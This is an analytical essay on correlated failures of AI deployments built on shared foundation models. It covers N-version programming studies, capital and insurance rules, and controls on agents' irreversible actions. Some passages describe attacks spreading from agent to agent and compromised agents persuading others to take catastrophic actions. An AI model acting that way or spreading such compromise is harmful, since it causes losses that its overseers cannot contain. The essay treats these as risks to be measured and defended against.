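Redundant hardware works well against physical wear because parts tend to wear out independently. Software does not wear out, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software.

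A nuclear reactor's safety system has several redundant divisions, which may all run the same program. In *BTP 7-19* (2012), its guidance for reviewers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that software errors "could defeat the redundancy achieved by hardware architecture". In a later revision, the NRC explained that a design defect can remain undetected despite rigorous testing until an unusual event or plant condition triggers it in several divisions at once.

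NRC reviewers currently evaluate "defense in depth and diversity" under *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), looking for other layers of protection that differ enough in design to keep working if the shared software fails. Identical copies of a system therefore count as protection against a broken circuit board but not against a defect in the program. A thousand deployments on one foundation model resemble those identical copies.

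Different software is only a partial remedy. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, points out that diversity adds complexity and offers little protection against errors in the requirements. If the specification gives the wrong temperature limit, both teams will program it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers hoped to solve the software problem by having several teams separately write a program from the same specification. In this method, called N-version programming, the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

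In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

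Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. That is about ten times the 127 expected if the versions failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures with far more than the 99% confidence they had required.

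Using separate institutions gave little protection against joint failures. One version from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. More than one student had forgotten that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point either at one end or in the middle, a mistake the specification did not cause.

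Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program. They concluded that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that redundancy is useless, and they advised against using the method in life-critical systems until more evidence was available.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1985, one of several results that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, review. Define the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible versions that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their versions fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

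Both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is above zero unless every input is equally hard, so separately written versions will fail together more often than that, even if nobody copied anything. Suppose 5% of inputs each cause 20% of versions to fail, and the other 95% cause no failures. An average version then fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.2% of inputs (5% × 0.2 × 0.2), which is 20 times the rate for independent failures and corresponds to a β of about 0.19.

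In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other:

Both fail = average difficulty under A × average difficulty under B + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance can be negative. If every input that is hard for method A is easy for method B, and vice versa, the two versions in the example never fail together, which is better than independence. If the two sets of hard inputs overlap only by chance, the versions fail together at exactly the 0.01% rate that independence gives. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to have a negative covariance, and their measured errors correlate positively. A language model that approves payments might be better paired with a conventional program that checks each payment against fixed limits, because an oddly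 worded request that makes the model err has no effect on the limits.

Ron and colleagues tested whether changing the AI supplier counts as using a different method. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

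Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that contains three points: they used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Among pairs of versions that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems, so switching systems helped only slightly. None of the versions from OpenAI's Codex that entered the main test failed, so a buyer would have gained more from choosing Codex than from using two systems, though nobody could have known in advance that Codex was the one to choose.

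Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. They consider this strong evidence for the method. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which caused 56% of all the failures. Without it, the single versions would have averaged about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their versions shared a fault.

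### Splitting 1,000 deployments

The company in the earlier example has 1,000 deployments. Each has a 1% yearly chance of an independent $1 million loss, and there is a 0.4% chance that a shared failure costs every deployment $1 million. Suppose the company splits the deployments equally between two suppliers, each with a 0.4% chance of a shared failure that affects only its own 500 deployments. The stand-alone charges still add up to $1,000 million.

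| Arrangement | ES at 99.5% | ES credit | VaR at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $804 million | 20% | $21 million |
| Two suppliers that fail independently | $508 million | 49% | $504 million |
| Two suppliers, where one failure brings the other half the time | $704 million | 30% | $503 million |

If the suppliers fail independently, both fail in only 0.0016% of years, and exactly one fails in about 0.8%. In almost all of the worst 0.5% of years, therefore, half the deployments fail, so ES is a little over $500 million. If the other supplier also fails half the time when one does, both fail in 0.2% of years. Those years make up two-fifths of the worst 0.5% and cost $1,000 million each.

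Adding a second supplier raises VaR when it should lower it. With one supplier, the shared failure is rarer than the 0.5% threshold, so VaR doesn't reflect the loss it would cause. With two independent suppliers, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.8%, which is above the threshold, so VaR includes a loss of about $504 million. A company under a VaR rule could therefore hold $483 million less capital by staying with one supplier, even though it would lose everything at once if that supplier failed. If each supplier had a 0.6% chance of failure, splitting would instead lower VaR from $1,000 million to about $505 million.

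ES is a better guide, but it also has a limitation here. Splitting the deployments leaves the average loss unchanged, because it replaces one large disaster with two that are half the size and, between them, twice as frequent. ES at 99.5% falls only if some of the disaster years then lie outside the worst 0.5%. In the example, none do once one supplier's failure brings the other's at least 75% of the time, and ES is then about $802 million or more. If each supplier's failure had a chance of only 0.2%, ES would be about $410 million with or without the split, even if the suppliers were independent. In that case, the split would reduce ES at the stricter 99.9% level from $1,000 million to about $510 million.

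The company also has no practical way to show that its suppliers are independent. If they are, both should fail in the same year once in 62,500 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Dependence is easier to show, as Knight and Leveson did with a million tests.

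### Two models on the same task

In engineering, redundancy usually means that two components do the same job. A pipe with two valves, for example, is unprotected only if both fail. A split portfolio lacks this redundancy because each deployment still relies on a single model. A company could add it by having both models examine every decision and acting only when they agree.

If the models fail independently and a disagreement costs nothing, this would lower ES from $804 million to about $23 million. If each model also fails in half the cases where the other does, ES would be about $410 million, still well below the $704 million for the split. Dependence matters far more here than in the split, because it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

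The assumption that disagreement causes no loss holds only where it is safe to stop. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that are controlled by two programs and turn red if the programs differ. On the Airbus A310, the system that controls the slats and flaps disconnects if its two programs disagree, and the crew can continue safely with backup procedures. A customer-service centre that stopped whenever its models disagreed would also stop whenever either supplier had an outage. It would make fewer costly mistakes but lose more working hours, and a capital rule would have to count both effects.

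### When the second supplier is nominal

Two suppliers can share a source of risk. A company might buy Claude directly from Anthropic and also through Amazon's cloud. That may help if one service goes down, but a fault in the model would affect both. The same applies if the makers of two specialist products, such as one for reading contracts and one for answering customers, have adapted the same base model.

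Suppose two vendors share a base model, which accounts for half of each vendor's 0.4% annual chance of failure, and the other half comes from the vendor's own servers and software. The base model then disables both vendors in 0.2% of years, and exactly one vendor fails in about 0.4%. These are the probabilities in the table's last row, so ES is about $704 million. If the entire 0.4% came from the base model, ES would return to $804 million and the company would get no extra credit for the second vendor. A company therefore needs to know where each vendor's failures would come from.

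A backup can also be independent in name only. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* warns that a fallback from another vendor may share the original model's defect, and that separate services can depend on the same training data or cloud provider. For an insurer whose image model misreads a type of building, the paper recommends a fallback that estimates losses from ordinary policy records without using the image model. This is close to Littlewood and Miller's idea of deliberately using a different method. The paper also proposes measuring how much dependence remains after each company fine-tunes a shared model on its own data, since fine-tuning could make two products built on that model less likely to fail in the same way.

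The benefit of a second supplier also depends on how many deployments it handles. If the company keeps 900 deployments with its main supplier and moves 100 to a fully independent one, ES falls only from $804 million to about $744 million. A rule that gave a fixed credit for having two suppliers would therefore give too much credit for a token contract.

### Dividing a fleet into segments

A company can also limit losses by controlling which of its agents can reach one another. This helps against problems that spread, such as an attack that moves from agent to agent through shared tools. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a company divides a large fleet into equal, unconnected segments, an outbreak that starts in one place can cause at most one segment's share of the damage. If each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others, as in the earlier example, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 310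 agents in a fleet of 1,000, but only about 31 if the fleet is divided into ten isolated segments. The result is exact only for very large fleets, and Nagaraj and Lee treat it as a design guide, not a guarantee.

A second supplier can help here too, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose half of each agent's contacts run on the other supplier's model and the attack never crosses over. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.6 others instead of 1.2, and the outbreak dies out. If the attack crosses over half the time, the number rises to 0.9, still too low for a large outbreak. Large outbreaks become possible again only if it crosses over more than two-thirds of the time. A modest difference between models could therefore help more here than in the split portfolio, where it only reduces the size of a disaster.

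Segments contain an outbreak only if they block every route by which it can spread. If agents in different segments can still send each other persuasive messages, and messages alone let each compromised agent compromise 1.2 others on average, an outbreak can reach about 310 agents however carefully the company has divided its networks and passwords. Segments also don't protect against a faulty update that arrives everywhere at once.

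Segmentation limits the damage from each entry point to one segment. An attacker who gets into four of the ten segments could still compromise about 124 agents, and one who gets into all ten could compromise all 310. Nagaraj and Lee consider this a realistic threat because AI makes it easy for attackers to search for many ways in. To claim credit for its segments, a company would therefore have to show that one attacker could not easily enter several of them. This is difficult if the segments all run on the same model and the same trick works on each.

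## What insurers do instead, and what a defensible credit would require

A second supplier or a divided fleet can reduce the loss from a shared failure, but someone still has to bear the rest. Insurers could hold capital against that remaining loss, less a credit for whatever part of it diversifies. In practice they cap what each policy pays, exclude AI from ordinary policies, or leave the wording unclear.

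### No cover for one model failing many customers

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions available in spring 2026. Three people classified each of the 1,430 combinations from public material and found a public position in only 461. Insurers advertised cover in 53% of these and excluded the threat in 20%. The other 28% were silent, meaning the policy neither clearly covered the threat nor excluded it. The 53% probably overstates what insurers would pay, because a threat counted as covered if the product page named it.

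None of the products protects an insurer against the combined losses when one foundation model fails and hundreds of policyholders claim at once. A single company might recover its own loss under an existing policy, depending on the wording.

The paper gives three reasons: the losses are not independent, the maximum loss keeps growing as more companies adopt the model, and a premium that covered the largest correlated loss would exceed what any customer would pay. The paper somewhat overstates the first, because it assumes that every company using the failed model has a claim at once, whereas the CrowdStrike outage disrupted only one in four of the Fortune 500. The third also needs adjusting, because a premium has to cover the expected loss and the cost of capital, not the maximum loss.

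Even so, the cost of capital can make the premium very high. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments on one model, each deployment has an expected loss of about $14,000 a year, and the portfolio needs $804,000 of capital per deployment. If investors want 6% a year on that capital, the premium comes to about $62,000 before expenses. Without the shared failure, it would be about $11,000.

There is demand for AI cover, but perhaps not at more than four times the expected loss. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people who make corporate insurance decisions in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover. Over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it, but that is far from agreeing to pay several times the expected loss.

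### Warnings from firms with something to sell

Insurers, brokers and modelling firms broadly agree that shared models create accumulation. They also have a commercial interest in the subject. Munich Re sells AI cover, Aon and Gallagher Re earn money by arranging insurance, and CyberCube sells risk analytics.

In *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Urosevic reports that Michael Berger, who heads AI insurance at Munich Re, warned that products built on one foundation model could make the same mistake. Berger also argued that insurers need not wait for claims, because sound test data can show how often a model errs. Testing works better for losses with separate causes than for losses with a shared cause. A test under fixed conditions can measure today's error rate, but not how often a bad update or a new attack will raise it for everyone.

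Gallagher Re is concerned that existing catastrophe models fit AI model failures poorly because these failures, unlike storms, have no natural boundary in place or time (Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses" (quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 2026). The same paper puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. If one failure exhausted 1,000 policies of $25 million each, insurers would owe $25 billion.

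*AI Catastrophe Risk*, CyberCube's framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes a more practical obstacle. An insurer scanning a company's systems from outside can find out that the company uses Claude, but not easily what for. The framework also cites a real case of a shared cause. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government, and released it again on 1 July. The withdrawal cut off every customer at once. Each customer's loss would depend on whether it had already moved important work to the model and could switch back.

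The firms' agreement shows that a model-wide failure is plausible, but none of these warnings includes an estimate of how often one will happen or what it will cost, so an insurer can't get a number for a capital formula from them.

### Exclusions and limits

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, the company that publishes it confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

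Some AI exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include a claim against a shop that loaded an out-of-date price list into its chatbot. Insurers could pool losses like this, which have causes specific to one policyholder, in the ordinary way. A narrower exclusion, for failures that hit many customers of one AI provider, would remove the accumulation risk and leave other AI losses insured. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* expects exclusions of this kind to come next, along with caps on the total an insurer pays for one provider's failure.

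Munich Re's aiSure product, on sale since 2018, uses contract terms to limit accumulation. It backs a company's promise to customers that its AI will perform to an agreed standard. Premiums rise with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports can reveal a cluster of failures early. A common fault could still trigger many guarantees, but the insurer knows the most it could owe on each.

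When insurers exclude AI losses, someone else bears them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer without insurance would bear most of a large loss itself. Insurers still carry other AI exposure that they have not priced. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention it. Jia and colleagues say that one AI failure could produce claims under several lines of insurance at once. An insurer that treats its cyber and professional liability policies as separate risks may therefore already be taking a diversification credit for AI losses without having decided to.

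The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about separate claims, but paying those is little evidence of whether insurers could pay thousands at once.

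### Six ways to share the loss

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares six arrangements for model-wide failures, listed here in the order in which it expects them to develop.

| Arrangement | How it would help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity from the AI provider | The provider pays some claims over its model's output | Providers refuse open-ended liability |
| Spreading work across providers | Fewer losses depend on one model | The second provider may be a backup in name only |
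| Insurer owned by its policyholders | Members keep routine losses and buy cover for large ones | Members need similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Insurers share losses from a named provider's failure | It is hard to define who belongs |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors lose money if a defined event occurs | No accepted definition of the event |
| Government backstop | The state pays above a threshold | No AI disaster has yet created the political will |

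The first two already exist. Several providers protect customers against copyright claims, for example, but not against claims for injury or discrimination.

When policyholders own their insurer, similar members are easier to insure together but also more likely to fail at the same time. The paper does not make this weakness explicit. A mutual insurer for airlines, for example, could have faced claims from several large members at once after the CrowdStrike update.

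The catastrophe bond needs a trigger that tracks losses. A bond that paid whenever a provider withdrew a model would have paid in June 2026 whether or not customers lost money. It would have paid nothing for a bad update that left the service running and gave customers wrong answers for four days.

For the government backstop, CSIS recommends the structure of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on American nuclear accidents. Each plant operator carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes after a large accident, and the government backs both. For AI, the AIUC report suggests about $500 million in the private layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The pool is of the same order of magnitude as the $25 billion in the example above, though neither figure is based on loss data.

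The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. Regulators know where every reactor is, but nobody has a similar list of the businesses that depend on a given model. The law would also have to define a qualifying event in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

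A backstop could also encourage concentration. The AIUC report warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has made companies less careful. If every company contributed the same amount to an AI pool regardless of which model it used, those that relied on the most popular model would pay too little for the accumulation they add. A contribution that rose with the model's share of the pool would correct this, but setting it would require the same data as a diversification credit.

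### What financial supervisors monitor

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has also warned that generative AI relies on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. Its October 2025 report described monitoring as being at an early stage. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the report named dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets among the vulnerabilities that are hardest to track, because data and transparency are lacking.

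The board suggested several indicators, which A-Team Insight summarises. Supervisors could record the share of firms' AI systems that comes from outside providers, keep registers of critical services and track incidents at those providers. They could also watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models, which might lead many firms to trade in the same direction.

More recent statements have concentrated on cyber risk and resilience. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair, called for resilience among critical technology providers and other common service providers as frontier models increase the threat of attack (Compliance Alliance). The board's later guidance on adopting AI is not meant to address frontier-model risks directly, although the board expects some of the practices to help (FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*). These measures would not set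 a capital charge, but a charge for shared failure would first need a register of which firms rely on which models.

### Four rules on one portfolio

A capital rule could start by pooling only losses whose causes are specific to one deployment and charging separately for losses from shared causes. For the 1,000 deployments, the pooled part is about $20 million, measured as expected shortfall (ES) at the 99.5% level.

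There are at least three ways to charge for the shared part:

- Plain addition gives no credit. Each deployment has a 0.4% chance of losing $1 million to a shared failure, which makes an ES of $800,000 on its own, or $800 million for all of them.
- A charge for the most-used model assumes that this model fails and counts the loss on every deployment that uses it. It ignores the probability of failure.
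- A partial credit adds the shared-cause charges within each supplier, then combines the suppliers with Basel's 0.6 formula for risks that have too few prices to model.

The table adds the $20 million for own-cause losses to each result and compares the total with the portfolio's actual ES. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and no total exceeds the $1,000 million sum of the stand-alone charges.

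| Arrangement | Actual ES | Plain addition | Most-used model | 0.6 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 804 | 820 | 1,000 | 820 |
| Two equal suppliers, independent | 508 | 820 | 520 | 680 |
| Two equal suppliers, where one failure brings the other half the time | 704 | 820 | 520 | 680 |
| Suppliers with 900 and 100 deployments, independent | 744 | 820 | 920 | 773 |

Plain addition is sufficient in every row, but the total is $820 million however the company divides its work. The charge for the most-used model is almost exactly right for two equal, independent suppliers. It is $184 million too low if their failures are linked and $284 million too low if they always fail together.

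The 0.6 formula gives some credit for a real split and little for a token one. It requires too much capital if the company's suppliers are independent, and $24 million too little in the third row. A weight of about 0.68 would eliminate that shortfall. A company could not bring the total below $500 million, however many suppliers it signed.

These results still assume a 0.4% chance of failure, which nobody can verify. When a supervisor rejects a bank's stress scenario, Basel rules set the charge at the largest possible loss. If each of the two equal suppliers carried a charge of $500 million, the 0.6 formula would give a total of about $845 million, a credit of 16%. That total would be enough even if the two suppliers always failed together, but only if the yearly chance of failure is no more than about 0.42%. Any rule that gives credit across suppliers requires some judgement about how likely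 they are to fail.

### What each rule would have to prove

Three conditions in Article 234 of the Solvency II rulebook are the hardest to meet for AI. An insurer must identify what drives the dependence between risks, allow for a lack of diversification in extreme scenarios, and justify its assumptions with evidence. The four parts of the proposed charge compare as follows.

| Rule | Drivers of dependence | Extreme scenarios | Evidence |
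|---|---|---|---|
| Pool own-cause losses | Needs the cause of each loss and a map of which agents can reach one another | Fails if losses can spread or have an infinite mean | Obtainable from claims and tests |
| Add shared-cause losses | Needs a list of shared causes | Passes, because it claims no credit | Needed to set the charges, not to justify a credit |
| Charge for the most-used model | Needs the base model behind every product | Fails if two models can fail together | Needs the loss per deployment, but no probability |
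| 0.6 formula across suppliers | Needs each supplier's base model, training sources and hosting | Passes in part, because the floor limits the error | Missing for severe failures |

Pooling own-cause losses comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but a company would gain a lot by labelling a shared loss as own-cause. Suppose a tenth of the 1% yearly losses in the example really come from one instruction template that can fail in every deployment on the same day. The average loss does not change, but the capital needed for these losses rises from $20 million to about $215 million. A rule should therefore treat a loss as shared until the company shows otherwise. Basel similarly requires a bank to demonstrate that company-specific risks are independent before it uses a parameter of zero.

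The 0.6 formula lacks evidence of how often models from different companies fail together in severe conditions. The benchmark correlations measure everyday errors, and the incidents of 2026 involved a common tester. Supervisors chose 0.6 for financial risks with few observed prices, so using it for AI suppliers would be a cautious convention rather than an empirical finding.

Better incident records would help. CSIS and the AIUC report both recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the American standards institute, modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. To support a diversification credit, the database would have to keep the model and version when it removed the company's name. It would also need to record how many deployments of the same version kept working, because otherwise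 nobody could tell a shared fault from a local one.

Public reports cannot fill the gap. A companion study to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* matched the 55 threats with 3,054 recorded incidents. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but no recorded incident involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. The study does not report the cost of claims, and none of the AI products in the survey has a published claims history.

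Somebody would also have to check what companies report. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent organisations from July 2027 to verify AI systems, and AIUC already makes its cover conditional on an audit with quarterly tests. Such auditors could confirm which base model a product uses and whether a backup takes over when the main model stops. CSIS strongly favours this approach, though Fathom, the non-profit that developed the Connecticut idea, sponsored CSIS's research. Audits could establish the facts about each company but not the chance that two suppliers fail together, so a supervisor would still have to set that figure.

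### Would a credit encourage the right choices?

A company could earn the credit by buying a second model that it hardly uses. The 0.6 formula limits the gain, because moving 100 of 1,000 deployments to the second model saves only $47 million of capital, compared with $140 million for an even split. The supervisor could also count base models instead of vendors and require the company to switch work to the backup at regular intervals, so that the credit depends on deployments that can run elsewhere.

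A company can also be better off with one safer model than with several weaker ones. If one model had a 0.1% yearly chance of a shared failure, putting all 1,000 deployments on it would give an ES of $216 million. Splitting them between two independent models with a 0.4% chance each would give $508 million. Plain addition and the 0.6 formula both handle this correctly if each supplier's charge reflects its own risk, because the safer model would then need only about $220 million. The charge for the most-used model doesn't account for that risk, so it would require $1,000 million for the safer model but only $520 million for the two weaker ones.

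It is hard to know which model is safer, because even 20 years without a shared failure would hardly distinguish a 0.1% yearly chance of such a failure from a 0.4% chance. Wider use may also make a model less safe. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis of deliberate attacks, an attacker gains more from a model that more agents use, while the cost of devising the attack may stay the same. A supervisor should therefore be slow to accept a very low failure probability for a single supplier, particularly the most popular one.

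Refusing any credit across suppliers would avoid these problems, but it would remove a reason to diversify. Under plain addition, a company that paid to integrate a second model would save no capital. Under the 0.6 formula, it would need $140 million less capital, saving $8.4 million a year if capital costs 6%. That would justify the cost of integration for some companies but not others, which is reasonable if the lower requirement reflects a real reduction in risk.

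For an insurer or a whole economy, the reduction may not be real. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 deployments, one company on model A and the other on model B. If model A fails, the first company loses $1,000 million. If both companies instead split their work evenly between the two models, each loses $500 million when model A fails. Each company is better protected against a single failure, but an insurer that covers both still loses $1,000 million. The insurer should therefore calculate any credit from its own total exposure to each model, rather than add up its customers' credits.

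### Harm that money cannot undo

A diversification credit reduces the capital a company holds. Nagaraj and Lee raise the more basic objection that capital is the wrong tool for irreversible harm, which only prevention can address.

Their proof concerns a single agent with three kinds of control. Review detects and blocks harmful actions, reversibility measures limit or undo the damage, and prevention removes the agent's ability to take a catastrophic action. The company sets a limit on ES, which in their example is $2,500 per session. If a catastrophic action costs at least θ and has a probability p no greater than 1 − τ, then without prevention:

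ES at level τ ≥ θ × p/(1 − τ)

With a minimum cost of $50,000, a probability of about 0.59% and ES at the 99% level, the bound is about $29,700, nearly 12 times the limit. The simulated ES is higher, at about $148,000, because many of the catastrophic actions cost more than the minimum. More review or reversibility cannot reduce the bound, so the company has to use prevention.

That conclusion assumes that review never stops a catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and note that if review stops such an action with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. In their example, the simulated ES shrinks by the same factor. Review that blocked 90% of catastrophic actions would reduce it to about $14,800. The company could meet its limit through review instead of prevention, but review would have to block about 98.3% of catastrophic actions.

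The assumption is reasonable for an alert that arrives after the agent has sent the money, but not when a person must approve the payment first. Another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations lets review stop these actions, with a 90% chance of success for each one reviewed. They also call it prevention when an irreversible action must go through a separate system with its own authorisation. Part of the result therefore depends on whether a required approval counts as review or prevention.

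Scale is a better argument for prevention than the theorem. In the simulation with working review, about 0.066% of sessions still end in an irreversible event, no matter how much review the company adds. At that rate, an agent fleet that handles a million sessions a year would have about 660 such events a year.

A company can sometimes reverse the loss from an irreversible action. The catastrophic action in the example is a payment, typically of about $80,000, that the company cannot recall, but a company with enough capital can repay the customer in full. By contrast, Laux and colleagues list a 2025 verdict in which a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. Capital can ensure that a family receives such an award, but it cannot make the death acceptable. A capital rule for AI would therefore need to be combined with limits on what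 agents may do, and holding more capital should not exempt a company from those limits.

Prevention could still lower the capital charge by making losses rarer or smaller. Nagaraj and Lee's result for a large fleet shows how. The part of the irreversible loss that comes from a shared shock is proportional to:

Exposed share of the fleet × (1 − strength of prevention)

Cutting the exposed share from 100% to 50% has the same effect as prevention that removes half of the extra risk from the shock. Detecting the action afterwards has no effect. A company could claim a lower charge for prevention or for a smaller exposed share, but the exposed share is hard to prove when agents can send each other messages. A compromised agent might persuade an agent outside the exposed group to take the same catastrophic action, so the company would have to test for that as well.
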